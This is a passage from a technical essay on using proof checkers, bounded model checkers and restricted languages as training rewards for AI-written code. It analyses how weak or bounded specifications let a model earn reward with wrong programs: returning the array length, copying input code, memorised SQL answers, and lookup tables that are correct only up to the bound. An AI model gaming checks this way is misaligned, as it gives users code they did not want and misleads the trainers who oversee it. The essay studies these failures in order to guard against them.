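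This implies nothing about typical programs, but it means that no budget for finding proofs is enough in every case. Amrollahi and colleagues limit each run of Lean to 120 seconds and allow 50 attempts, and any such limits will exclude some programs that have a proof.

### Proof kernels and solvers

How much of the proof the model must write depends on the checker. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, which people use for both mathematics and programs. Each is built around a small program, called a kernel, that checks every step of a complete proof, much as in the eight lines above. Users rarely write out all the steps. They give short commands, which other parts of the system expand into a full proof for the kernel to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to this process, points out that bugs in the search for a proof do not matter, since the kernel checks whatever the search produces.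 Lean's kernel is also small enough for other people to write their own versions. Carneiro's version can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original.

Ma and colleagues use Dafny, Verus and Nagini (a similar tool for Python), which require much less from the model. The model supplies only annotations such as (A) and (B), and an automatic SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver looks for the missing steps. Such a solver takes a formula about numbers, arrays and the like, and tries to show that no values can make it false. For Find, the solver has to discover the eight-line argument itself. Formulas that combine "for all" with arithmetic have no general decision method, so the solver may run out of time without finding a proof.

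*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an essay from the formal verification company Galois, describes a trade-off between automation and expressiveness. Restricting the logic makes reasoning easier to automate, and SMT solvers are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day on its access controls. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, but someone has to supply the proof. In the essay's experiment, a coding agent wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again until the proof passed or the agent got stuck.

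A reward of 0 is easier to interpret when it comes from a kernel. When Lean's kernel rejects a proof, the proof as written almost always has a gap, whereas a Dafny timeout may mean only that the solver would have succeeded with one more hint. The two methods can also work together, as in Sun's patches for Linux, where an SMT solver finds the proof and records every step for a small checker to verify.

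### Whether checking a proof always stops

Checking a proof is plainly decidable for the eight lines above, but the same claim, which people often make about proof checking, is not quite true for Lean. Lean allows a proof to skip steps that are only calculation. It treats two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, as interchangeable if calculation turns one into the other. Lean's term for this is definitional equality, and the kernel has to test for it constantly.

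In a talk on the same project, Carneiro explains why no algorithm can do this perfectly. Take any Turing machine M, and define a function that runs M, checks after each step whether it is still running, and returns 0 once it has stopped. The function evaluates to 0 if M halts and runs forever otherwise. Lean normally rejects definitions that might never finish, but it accepts this one inside a proof that starts from a suitable false assumption, since anything follows from a falsehood. An algorithm that could always tell whether the function's value equals 0 would then solve the halting problem.

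Lean's kernel works around this by recognising only some of the equalities that hold in theory. It remains sound because it never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones. As a result, the relation is not transitive, as Lean's reference manual mentions. The kernel may accept that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. Mentioning B explicitly in the proof fixes this. Carneiro describes such failures as extremely rare.

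A second problem is that the kernel's calculations can go on forever. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found an expression in this kind of logic that never finishes simplifying, and Carneiro's paper gives a version in a few lines of Lean. Lean's kernel has time and depth limits in many places, but not everywhere. Carneiro's checker instead counts nested calls of its main functions and stops with an error if they exceed 1,000. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

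A reward only requires a limit on how long the checker runs. A checker that accepts only proofs it can confirm within a fixed number of steps, and rejects everything else, always stops. It also stays sound, because it would accept the same proofs without the limit. The limit makes it reject some valid proofs, but no fixed checker accepts every correct program even without a limit, and the model can often get a rejected proof accepted by spelling out more of it. The unit of the limit matters a little, because a limit in steps produces the same result on every computer, while a limit in seconds, such as the 30 that Ma and colleagues allow Dafny, can pass a proof on a fast machine and fail it on a slow one.

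## The view that the specification is now the limit

Even if the checker is sound and always stops, and every task has a solution the model can prove correct, the model can still earn the reward with a program nobody wanted, as in the earlier customer log example. On this view, supplied proofs have largely dealt with the problem of computing acceptance, and the limit on the reward is now whether the specification φ matches the intent ψ.

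The distinction is much older than AI-written code. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, called a program without its specification "no more than half a conjecture". In the published debate that followed, *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989), he described the specification as a firewall between two problems. The "correctness problem" is how to build something that meets the specification, which Dijkstra approached through symbol manipulation. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like to have something that meets the specification, which calls for psychology and experimentation. A proof checker works only on the correctness problem.

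### The set of false rewards

For a given task, the programs that can earn a false reward form the set

F = {p : the checker accepts p for φ with some certificate, but p does not do ψ}.

Because the checker is sound, every program in F meets φ, so stronger proof checking can't remove any of them. A sound checker has no bugs that make it reward programs that violate φ, so there are none to fix. Making the checker more complete, or giving its solver more time, lets more programs through, so F stays the same or grows.

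A stricter checker could shrink F, but because it has no information about ψ, it would reject right programs along with wrong ones. Removing only the wrong programs requires changing φ. Adding hidden tests to the reward also counts as changing φ, because each test adds a requirement on the program.

### Find with parts missing

Without its third postcondition, which excludes earlier matches, Find may return the array's length or any index that holds `x`. For the array [7, 5, 7] and `x` = 7, the specification then allows 0, 2 and 3, although only 0 is right. The program that always returns the length is therefore in F.

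Without the second postcondition, which requires a true match, Find may return any index up to and including the first match. For [3, 5, 7] and `x` = 7, it may return 0, 1 or 2, and the program that always returns 0 is in F.

If the first postcondition were deleted instead, the second would read `a[i]` at an index that might be negative, and Dafny would report an error in the specification itself. Verifiers catch this kind of error, but they don't catch a well-defined specification that describes the wrong behavior.

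These wrong programs are also easier to prove than the right one, because they have no loop and need no invariants. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at Find without its third postcondition:

- Three attempts return the array's length.
- One writes the correct loop with invariant (A), which is all that this weaker specification requires.
- Four write the correct loop but leave out the invariant.

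The checker accepts the first four of eight attempts and rejects the rest. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives the accepted attempts an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones −1. But only one of the accepted programs is correct, and all four rejected programs are, so the update makes three wrong programs more likely and four correct ones less likely.

Correcting a specification can open a new gap. Take the user who wants the last index that holds `x`, and who notices that the three postconditions ask for the first. The obvious correction is to make the third postcondition exclude later matches instead of earlier ones:

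```
ensures forall j :: i < j < a.Length ==> a[j] != x  // (3') no later match
```

A program that always returns the array's length now passes, because no positions come after it. In the original, the third postcondition also guaranteed that `x` was absent whenever the result was the length, and the new version has lost this. The user needs a fourth postcondition:

```
ensures i == a.Length ==>
  forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != x       // (4) truly absent
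```

With this addition, the specification again allows exactly one answer for each input.

### What a full specification still leaves out

A specification can fix the output for every input and still omit things that matter to the user. A version of Find that searches the array a thousand times and returns the last result meets all three original postconditions, since they don't limit running time. They don't rule out printing the array's contents either. Dafny does prevent Find from changing the array, because a method may modify only what it declares, but in many other languages the specification would have to rule out such changes explicitly.

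These omissions can make code insecure. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an AI system rewriting a library for encrypted connections. The new code returns the right results, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing the code. A proof rules out this leak only if the specification requires the running time to be independent of the key.

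De Moura, who created Lean, argues that tests can be gamed but that "a proof cannot be gamed". This is true of a proof of a fixed statement, but the statement may still allow unwanted programs. De Moura's main example is a version of the compression library zlib that Claude, a general-purpose AI model, wrote in Lean. Claude proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. If that theorem were the whole specification, a model that could write both functions could earn the reward by having each return its input unchanged. The real project avoided this by implementing an existing format and running the library's own tests.

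### Too weak, too strong and contradictory

A specification is too weak if some wrong program meets it. *SpecRL* (2026) includes a Dafny method for finding the largest number in an array of natural numbers. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so a program that returns the sum of the elements also meets it.

Extra preconditions also weaken a specification, because a program may do anything on the inputs they exclude. The zlib theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte, a limit Claude added to complete the proof. A contradictory precondition excludes every input, so any program passes. Ma and colleagues guard against such changes during training by checking that the submitted specification matches the original exactly. This stops the model from weakening φ, but it doesn't help if φ was too weak from the start.

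A specification is too strong if some right program fails it. Suppose a user's arrays are always sorted, but nobody states this as a precondition. A binary search does what the user wants but gives wrong answers on unsorted arrays, so no valid proof exists for it. The model can still earn the reward with a linear search, so training favours the slower program. The harm is greater when φ rejects every right program and accepts a wrong one, because then only wrong programs earn the reward. This happens to the user who wants the last index but specifies the first, whose specification is both too weak and too strong.

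A specification with contradictory postconditions allows no output for some input. Suppose someone changes Find's first postcondition to require an index strictly below the array's length, forgetting that `x` may be absent. For an array without `x`, no result can satisfy both this and the second postcondition. One such input makes the whole task impossible, because a proof must cover every input. A test suite would reveal the contradiction only if it included such an array.

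With an all-or-nothing reward, every attempt at an impossible task scores 0, so the task gives GRPO no training signal. This mostly wastes computation, but if the checker has a bug, only submissions that exploit it are rewarded. If the checker doesn't require programs to stop, an endless loop also passes, because it never returns a wrong answer.

Training teams are more likely to notice some of these errors than others. A task that never yields a reward stands out in the training records, but one whose specification is too weak looks like an easy task that the model has learned to solve.

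### Why this is not another undecidability result

A program that always stops, takes a single bit and returns a single bit can compute only four functions, and two runs are enough to tell which. A machine can settle every question about the program's behaviour, but not which of the four functions the user wanted. A device that answered every halting question wouldn't help, because only the user has the missing information.

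In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) represent intent as the set of programs a user would accept. They point out that this set need not be decidable or even semi-decidable. But the one-bit program shows that the difficulty would remain even if the set were simple. Rice's theorem applies to formally defined properties of programs, so it does not apply to an intent that nobody has written down.

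If someone does write part of the intent as a formula, ψ′, a machine might check whether φ implies ψ′, meaning that every output φ allows also satisfies ψ′. This is undecidable in general. Let φ allow any list of natural numbers as output, and let ψ′ require that a given polynomial with integer coefficients is not zero for those numbers. Then φ implies ψ′ exactly when the polynomial has no solution in natural numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) builds its argument on this fact and supplies a short C program that searches for solutions and runs forever on x² + 1, which has none.

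A person can see at once that x² + 1 is never zero, because squares are never negative. That argument can serve as a certificate that φ implies ψ′, just as a certificate can show that a program meets φ. The remaining question is whether ψ′ matches ψ. Someone could prove that ψ′ implies a further formula, but a person would still have to compare the last formula with what they want. Councilman and colleagues conclude that only the user can make this comparison.

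Adding formulas can still help if the last one is easier to judge than the first. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for a fast one. The user then only has to understand the slow program, and a proof shows that the fast one always returns the same results.

### The intent gap

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurs more than once. A language model typically writes a program for the first reading. A user who meant the second could state it with two postconditions:

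- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

These two conditions determine which numbers belong in the result, but they are still too weak. The list [4, 1, 1, 3] meets both, so a program meant to remove duplicates could add them and still satisfy the specification. A condition on the length of the result would prevent this, but would still allow the numbers to appear in any order.

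Experts also miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An automated check revealed the problem. Across the evaluation, such checks found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, with copy-paste errors that the reviewers had missed.

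Asking several models doesn't necessarily expose an ambiguity either. Councilman and colleagues work with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, from the controlling machine to the remote one, or from the remote machine to the controlling one. The team meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote only code that copied the file from the controlling machine.

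Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reaches the same view by considering the cost of proofs. The seL4 operating system kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs far cheaper, so that the challenge becomes defining the specification. That would still be progress, since writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. AI could also help translate between formal and natural language, and Kleppmann considers the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk".

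Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck, because there is no authority on their correctness "other than the user". The problem grows with the number and length of the specifications. Someone who wants one program can read three postconditions carefully. The median specification in DafnyBench, one of the two collections on which Ma and colleagues trained their models, is 16 lines long. In the other, SWE-Proof, which is based on real software issues, the median is 117 lines, with four preconditions and eight postconditions. Few teams could afford to have experts read thousands of specifications that long.

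Language models can write the specifications instead, but *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) warns that errors in a generated specification can change the difficulty of the coding task and even its objective. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that a compiler's type check finds malformed specifications but doesn't show that a well-formed one matches the user's intent.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports how often verified programs fail hidden tests. In the system it describes, language models write a Dafny specification from a problem description, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Another tool translates the result into Rust. Of 1,080 fully verified solutions to short exercises, 124 (11.48%) failed the hidden tests. On contest problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause,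 but the team could not separate them from other causes, such as faults in the translation or in the tests. Solutions that passed may also have had wrong specifications.

### False rewards and hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that applies to these rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing what to submit, possibly at random, and J is the average reward it earns. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

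J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let J₁ be the probability that the checker accepts a submission, and J₂ the probability that the program does what the user intended. For Find without its third postcondition, suppose policy π always submits the correct loop with no invariants, and policy π′ always submits the program that returns the length. Moving from π to π′ raises J₁ from 0 to 1 and lowers J₂ from 1 to 0, so the two functions rank the policies in opposite orders.

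For policies that always make the same submission, the two rewards are hackable exactly when some accepted program is wrong and some rejected program is right. The second condition is nearly always true, because a right program can come with a bad proof. So for these policies, one accepted program that is wrong is normally enough to make the rewards hackable.

Even a perfect specification does not rule out reward hacking when policies can choose at random. One policy might always submit a correct program without a proof, so its expected reward from the checker, J₁, is 0 and its expected true reward, J₂, is 1. Another might submit a correct program with a valid proof half the time and a wrong program, which the checker rejects, the other half, so both values are 1/2. The second policy earns more from the checker, although the first is always correct. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over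 the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

By this definition almost any practical reward is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test for rewards that correlate with the true goal under some base policy. Such a reward is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does worse on the true goal than the base policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads to specification hacking, which means earning the reward by meeting a flawed specification without doing the intended task.

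### How far the view reaches

For some tasks, nobody can write an adequate specification. A formula can require every button on a web page to be on the screen and large enough to press, but it can't require the page to look good. Terry Winograd made a similar objection to Dijkstra in the 1989 debate. The designers of a drawing program have to decide, for example, what happens when someone drags the cursor out of the window while drawing a rectangle. Winograd argued that Dijkstra's method assumed someone else had already done the hard work of producing a suitable specification. Richard Karp quoted John Ousterhout, who considered large programs "inherently unspecifiable" because their builders often find out their idea of how the system should behave was wrong.

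Lahiri acknowledges a version of this problem, asking what a postcondition would even mean for a machine learning pipeline. In such cases a proof-checked reward can cover only part of the intent, and something else, such as human judgement, has to cover the rest.

Memory safety is at the other extreme. It forbids a program from, for instance, reading outside an array. The rule is short, the same for every program, and close to what people mean by the term. Dafny checks array bounds even when the specification doesn't mention them. Specification error is a minor concern for someone who only wants to know whether an existing program ever reads outside its arrays.

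However, memory safety is far too weak as the only requirement on new code, since a version of Find that always returns 0 is memory-safe. Vempaty and colleagues found a similar problem when they reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had checked basic properties such as termination, but not whether the programs solved the exercises.

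Rewriting existing software falls between these extremes. If the task is to make a program faster without changing its results, the old program can serve as the specification, and a timer can measure the speed. The model then has to reproduce the old program's bugs too, which is right if other software relies on them but wrong if the user wanted them fixed.

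## The view that bounded verification is enough

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and every real computer has a fixed amount. Suppose a program's whole state, including its memory and its current position in the code, fits into n bits, and the program receives no new input while it runs. It then has at most 2^n possible states, and each state leads to exactly one next state. Within 2^n steps the program either stops or returns to an earlier state, and if it returns, it repeats the same cycle forever. A machine can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it for 2^n steps, and whether it is correct by doing this for every input.

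So the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, but this procedure takes far too much computation to be practical. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so the number of possible states has 2,467 digits, and each further bit doubles the number of states. In a 2023 discussion on a Rust language forum, *Can we automatically check that code from ChatGPT is correct?*, one participant objected that the correctness of arbitrary programs is undecidable. Another replied that combinatorial explosion limits automatic provers long before Rice's theorem does.

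Bounded verification avoids most of this effort by checking every input or execution up to a fixed size and ignoring anything larger. If this is enough, a training team needs neither a decision procedure for all programs nor a certificate from the model.

### Why the input needs a limit

A limit on running time alone does not make correctness decidable. The earlier program simulates q on w for as many steps as the array has elements before running Find. If it returns −1 instead of looping forever when q halts in that time, its running time grows only in proportion to the array's length, but it is still correct exactly when q never halts on w. A flat limit, such as 1,000 steps for every input, would exclude all correct versions of Find, because searching a long array takes more steps than that.

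A machine can check all the cases if the array's length is limited and its elements have a fixed size, as they do in most programming languages. If arrays have at most three elements, for example, the program simulates q for at most three steps.

### Bounded model checking

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced the main technique, bounded model checking. Until then, programs for checking hardware designs stored sets of states in a data structure called a binary decision diagram, which can grow exponentially and exhaust memory (Biere, 2003). Bounded model checking instead writes all executions up to some length as one logical formula and passes it to a solver. CBMC applies the technique to C programs, and Kani translates Rust programs for the same engine (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, *Kani*, 2026).

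Take a version of Find with 32-bit integers, and let the array's length n be at most 3. The tool first unrolls the loop, replacing it with three copies of its body, each behind a test of the loop condition. It then gives every successive value of `i` its own name:

```
i0 = 0
i1 = i0 + 1  if i0 < n and a[i0] != x,  otherwise i0
i2 = i1 + 1  if i1 < n and a[i1] != x,  otherwise i1
i3 = i2 + 1  if i2 < n and a[i2] != x,  otherwise i2
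```

Together with the condition 0 ≤ n ≤ 3, these lines describe every run of Find on every such array, with i3 as the result. The tool now adds the claim that i3 violates one of the postconditions. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, give the general form, which without their subscripts is

Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ).

Here τ is an execution, E(τ) means that the program can produce τ within the bound, and P(τ) means that τ has the required property. A SAT solver (for formulas whose variables are true or false) or an SMT solver searches for values that make Φ true. Any such values give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. If there are none, the property holds for every execution within the bound.

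For the faulty version that starts with `i := 1`, the solver might return the empty array. The result is then 1, which exceeds the array's length and so violates the first postcondition.

To check that three copies of the loop body are enough, the tool can add an unwinding assertion, the claim that the loop condition is false after the last copy. The assertion holds for Find because if the loop has moved forward three times, `i` is 3 and cannot be below n. With only two copies it would fail, and the solver might return the counterexample [1, 2, 3] with `x` = 9, where the loop still has an element to check. Without the assertion, a tool using two copies could silently leave out all the runs that need a third iteration.

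The user writes none of these formulas, only a short harness that sets up the inputs and states the property. For a Rust version of Find it could look like this:

```
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(4)]
fn check_find() {
    let a: [i32; 3] = kani::any();          // any three integers
    let n: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n <= 3);                   // any length up to 3
    let x: i32 = kani::any();
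    let i = find(&a[..n], x);
    assert!(i <= n);                        // (1) in range
    if i < n { assert!(a[i] == x); }        // (2) a true match
    for j in 0..i { assert!(a[j] != x); }   // (3) no earlier match
}
```

The limit is 4 instead of 3 because Kani also counts the final test of the loop condition. Similarly, an example in *KaPilot* (2026) checks strings of length 32 with a limit of 33.

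If Kani accepts, Find always stops with the right answer on arrays of up to three elements. The check covers about 2^128 inputs, far too many to run one by one, and requires no loop invariant. It proves nothing about arrays of four elements.

### What speaks for bounded checks

With a bounded check, the model submits only a program, so a correct loop passes even without invariants.

A bounded checker's rejection also comes with a counterexample, so training could penalise the rejected program with more confidence than one that timed out in Dafny. The checker's model of the program can still be inaccurate, so the counterexample is worth confirming by running the program on it.

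For some functions, the bound excludes no inputs. Carl Kadie, who started the forum discussion, had asked ChatGPT how to test whether `a + 1 < b` for two 32-bit integers without overflow, which happens when `a` is the largest 32-bit number. Kadie used Kani to check ChatGPT's code against a specification, a slower version that first converts both numbers to 128 bits. The two inputs total only 64 bits, so a check like this can cover every possible input. But for a harder task, inserting a range into a sorted list of ranges, Kadie reported that neither ChatGPT nor Kani could handle it.

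Programmers already use bounded checks on a large scale. Delmas and colleagues report that one project runs more than 16,000 Kani harnesses on every change to Rust's standard library. Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects in C and Rust. The median harness had seven lines, and 97.2% of the checks finished within the limits on time and memory. But most checks covered a single function or a small group of functions, and they reached a smaller share of the code in larger projects.

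### The small-scope hypothesis

Bounded checks are most useful if programs that fail at all usually fail on some small input. The software researcher Daniel Jackson called this assumption the small-scope hypothesis. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives the intuition that a five-line routine for deleting from a linked list is unlikely to work for every size up to 1,007 and fail at 1,008.

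Several experiments support the hypothesis for ordinary bugs. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) tested programs written in Whiley and found diminishing benefits from larger scopes. In *Etna* (2026), small search trees were generally enough to reveal the bugs in search-tree code. For some tasks, larger trees made random testing worse at finding the bugs.

The most direct measurement comes from SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searched for small databases on which AI-written queries gave different results from human-written reference queries, varying the maximum number of rows per table from 1 to 7. Raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond three exposed few more.

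Some bugs, however, appear only on very large inputs. The midpoint bug in Java's binary search requires an array with more than a billion elements, so no feasible bound on the array's length would have revealed it. These experiments also used mistakes that people or models made by accident, or that researchers planted to resemble accidents, so they provide little evidence about programs that a training process has selected for passing a bounded check.

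### Bounded checks as rewards for compiler optimisation

Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, and a rewrite must not change what the program does. Translation validation checks each rewrite separately by comparing the code before and after. Alive2 does this for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, by using an SMT solver to search for an input on which the two versions differ. Alive2 follows loops only up to a set number of iterations.

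Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 in the reward for a model of 3 billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO on 34,190 pairs of functions before and after optimisation. Their basic reward was

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the output has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the input, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the output of LLVM's hand-written optimiser. The last term, b, measures textual similarity to that optimiser's output on a scale from 0 to 1, so that failed attempts still receive some reward. Fang and colleagues also trained the model to predict Alive2's error messages for its own faulty attempts and then correct the code.

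This reward has a gap unrelated to bounds. Code that the model returns unchanged is always equivalent to the input, so it scores at least 2, while a rewrite that Alive2 rejects scores at most 2. Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs on 4,386 test functions passed Alive2, but 56.8% were plain copies. The terms for matching LLVM's optimiser gave real improvements a higher reward than copying, and a later training stage rewarded only code that was both equivalent and estimated to run faster. After that stage, 89.9% of outputs passed and only 1.5% were copies. The estimated speedup over unoptimised code was 2.30 times, close to the 2.39 of LLVM's optimiser.

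Alive2 also judged the final results, so errors beyond its bound would not have shown up in them. This probably matters little for these tasks, since the optimisations rewrite short sequences of instructions and rarely depend on how often a loop runs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) nevertheless describes Alive2's limits as inherent, and uses a language model to write Lean proofs of equivalence instead.

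### Bounded checks as rewards for database queries

No algorithm can decide whether two SQL queries give the same result on every database. Training usually avoids the problem by running the model's query and a reference query on one example database and rewarding the model if the results match. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) added a second check with *VeriEQL* (2024), a tool that looks for a database of limited size on which two queries differ. Zhu and Choi limited each check to two rows per table and 30 seconds.

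Even with so small a bound, VeriEQL refuted an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries in a 300-step pilot training run, and the rate did not fall as the model improved. One query averaged item prices when the question was about order totals. It had passed because each of the customer's orders in the example database contained a single item.

In the full training runs, a query earned 0 if its result on the example database was wrong. If the result was right, the query earned 0.8 when VeriEQL found a difference and 1 when it found none or reached no verdict. Zhu and Choi chose 0.8 over 0 because VeriEQL does not support every SQL feature and can fail. The effect of the deduction depends on the other attempts at the same task. With the GRPO formula, if half the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0.8, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. But if half earn 0.8 and half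 earn 0, those with 0.8 receive the +1.

The new reward, which also penalized ignoring background information in the task, raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points on two test sets. Zhu and Choi did not measure VeriEQL's share of this gain. The quality of the reference queries, which act as the specification, had a larger effect. Experts had found errors in 52% of them. Training on corrected references raised the base model's accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points, while training on the uncorrected ones lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0, even with the new reward.

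Klopfenstein and colleagues reached a similar result when they used bounded checks to re-grade ten systems on 1,533 questions. With up to five rows per table, measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. They inspected 50 of the disagreements for one system by hand. The reference query was wrong in more than half of them, the system's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. Bounded checks were good at finding differences between the two queries but didn't show which query was wrong.

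### A program that is right only up to the bound

Suppose that a training team rewards versions of Find that pass a bounded check on arrays of up to three elements. This program earns the full reward:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
{
  if a.Length > 3 { return 0; }  // wrong on most longer arrays
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != x {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

A bounded check is an exact check of a weaker specification, which is the original with the added precondition `a.Length <= 3`. The program meets this weaker specification, so the checker is correct to accept it, but the checker is unsound for the original specification. The bound therefore replaces undecidability with a specification error, and it allows false rewards for programs that are correct up to the bound and wrong somewhere beyond it.

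The reward gives a model little incentive to write such a program for Find, because doing so takes an extra line. The incentive is stronger when small cases are much easier than the general one. If a bounded check for a primality test covers numbers up to 100, a program that looks up its input in a list of the 25 primes in that range passes, and the model doesn't have to learn a general algorithm.

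The team knows that the bound leaves out exactly the arrays with more than three elements, whereas nobody can list everything that a hand-written specification leaves out. It can therefore use other checks for longer arrays, and almost any test on one would catch the program above. Zhu and Choi's reward combines checks in this way. A query that wrongly ends with `LIMIT 2`, which cuts the result to two rows, can be indistinguishable from the right query when tables have at most two rows, but it fails on an example database with 800 customers. A query that wrongly ends with `LIMIT 1000` would pass both checks.

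Harnesses can also have gaps that are harder to see. In the sample that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, 54% of checks set loop bounds, 63% restricted the inputs with preconditions, and 31.2% replaced some functions with simplified models. Thirty-five harnesses contained errors in the property itself. People wrote most of these harnesses, and a team that generated thousands of harnesses for training would have to look for the same faults.

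### Larger and hidden bounds

Raising the bound can still miss errors that appear only beyond it, and the computation needed rises quickly. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two short SQL queries for which an existing method produces a formula with 2,916 parts at one row per table and 18,001 at three rows. The paper's own encoding is much more compact and cut checking time by up to 98.6%, but it still needs a bound.

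Hiding the bound makes it harder to exploit. Suppose the checker draws the maximum array length at random from 1 to 10 for each attempt. A program that is correct only up to length 3 then passes 30% of the time, while one that is correct up to length 10 always passes. Training therefore favours programs that are correct up to the largest possible bound. It still has no effect beyond that bound, but a model without access to the limit can't easily write a program that fails just above it, so a general solution becomes the safer choice.

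Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, tested hidden checks on SQL queries, using ordinary rather than exhaustive tests. A reward based on one visible database gave full marks to 29.5% of realistic buggy queries and 54.1% of queries the team wrote to cheat, for instance by returning a memorised answer. Adding two hidden, altered copies of the database reduced these figures to 16.8% and 1.9%, without rejecting any of 2,847 correct queries. With a single visible database as large as all three combined, only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed, but every query with a memorised answer still did. Database size therefore mattered more than secrecy for catching accidental bugs, but less for catching cheating.

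However, the hidden copies did not produce a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with each reward. On their own test set, it answered 8.4% of questions correctly with the hidden copies and 11.7% without them, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. The two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of attempts, so the stricter one had little to correct.

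### Proofs that a bound is enough

For some programs, including the original Find, correctness on small inputs implies correctness on all inputs. If the first element of a non-empty array is `x`, Find correctly returns 0. Otherwise, it steps past that element and behaves as it would on the rest of the array, so its result is one more than its result on the shorter array. If the shorter array's result meets the postconditions, so does the longer one's. Therefore, if Find failed on any non-empty array, it would also fail on one with one element fewer, and so on down to the empty array, so checking the empty array is enough.

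The program that returns 0 beyond length 3 does not have this property. With `x` = 4, it returns 2 on [2, 3, 4], so the property would require it to return 3 on [1, 2, 3, 4], but it returns 0. The bounded check cannot detect this because it never runs the program on four elements. Someone has to prove that the program treats long arrays like short ones, and that proof is also a certificate, even if it is simpler than a full proof of correctness.

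A tool can sometimes find the proof itself. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* describes a method for doing this for certain routines that walk through lists and similar structures, by showing that any failure on a large input implies one on a smaller input. The longer-term aim is to describe a class of programs, recognisable from their text alone, for which checking up to a certain size is always enough. In Kani, Delmas and colleagues instead let programmers annotate a loop with an invariant, which extends a check from a fixed number of iterations to any number. For Find, these invariants would be much the same as those Dafny needs.

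## The view that restricted languages are enough

A bounded check avoids undecidability by limiting the size of the inputs, and another way to avoid it is to limit the language. A decidable fragment is a restricted language of programs or formulas for which some algorithm always answers the question asked. If both the program and its specification stay within such a fragment, a checker can settle correctness for inputs of every size, and the model needs to submit only the program. On this view, undecidability comes from using general-purpose languages, which many useful tasks don't need.

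### Why it is not enough that programs always stop

Correctness can remain undecidable even in a language where every program halts, although the proof of Rice's theorem uses the halting problem. *The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes such a language. A LOOP program stores non-negative integers in registers. It can copy a register, set it to 0, add 1 to it, or repeat a block of code as many times as a register's value when the loop begins. Changing that register inside the loop does not change the number of repetitions, so every program halts.

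Even so, no algorithm can decide whether two LOOP programs are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result for every input. Take any program q and input w, and compare these two programs:

```
H(t): simulate q on w for t steps;
      return 1 if q has halted, otherwise 0
Z(t): return 0
```

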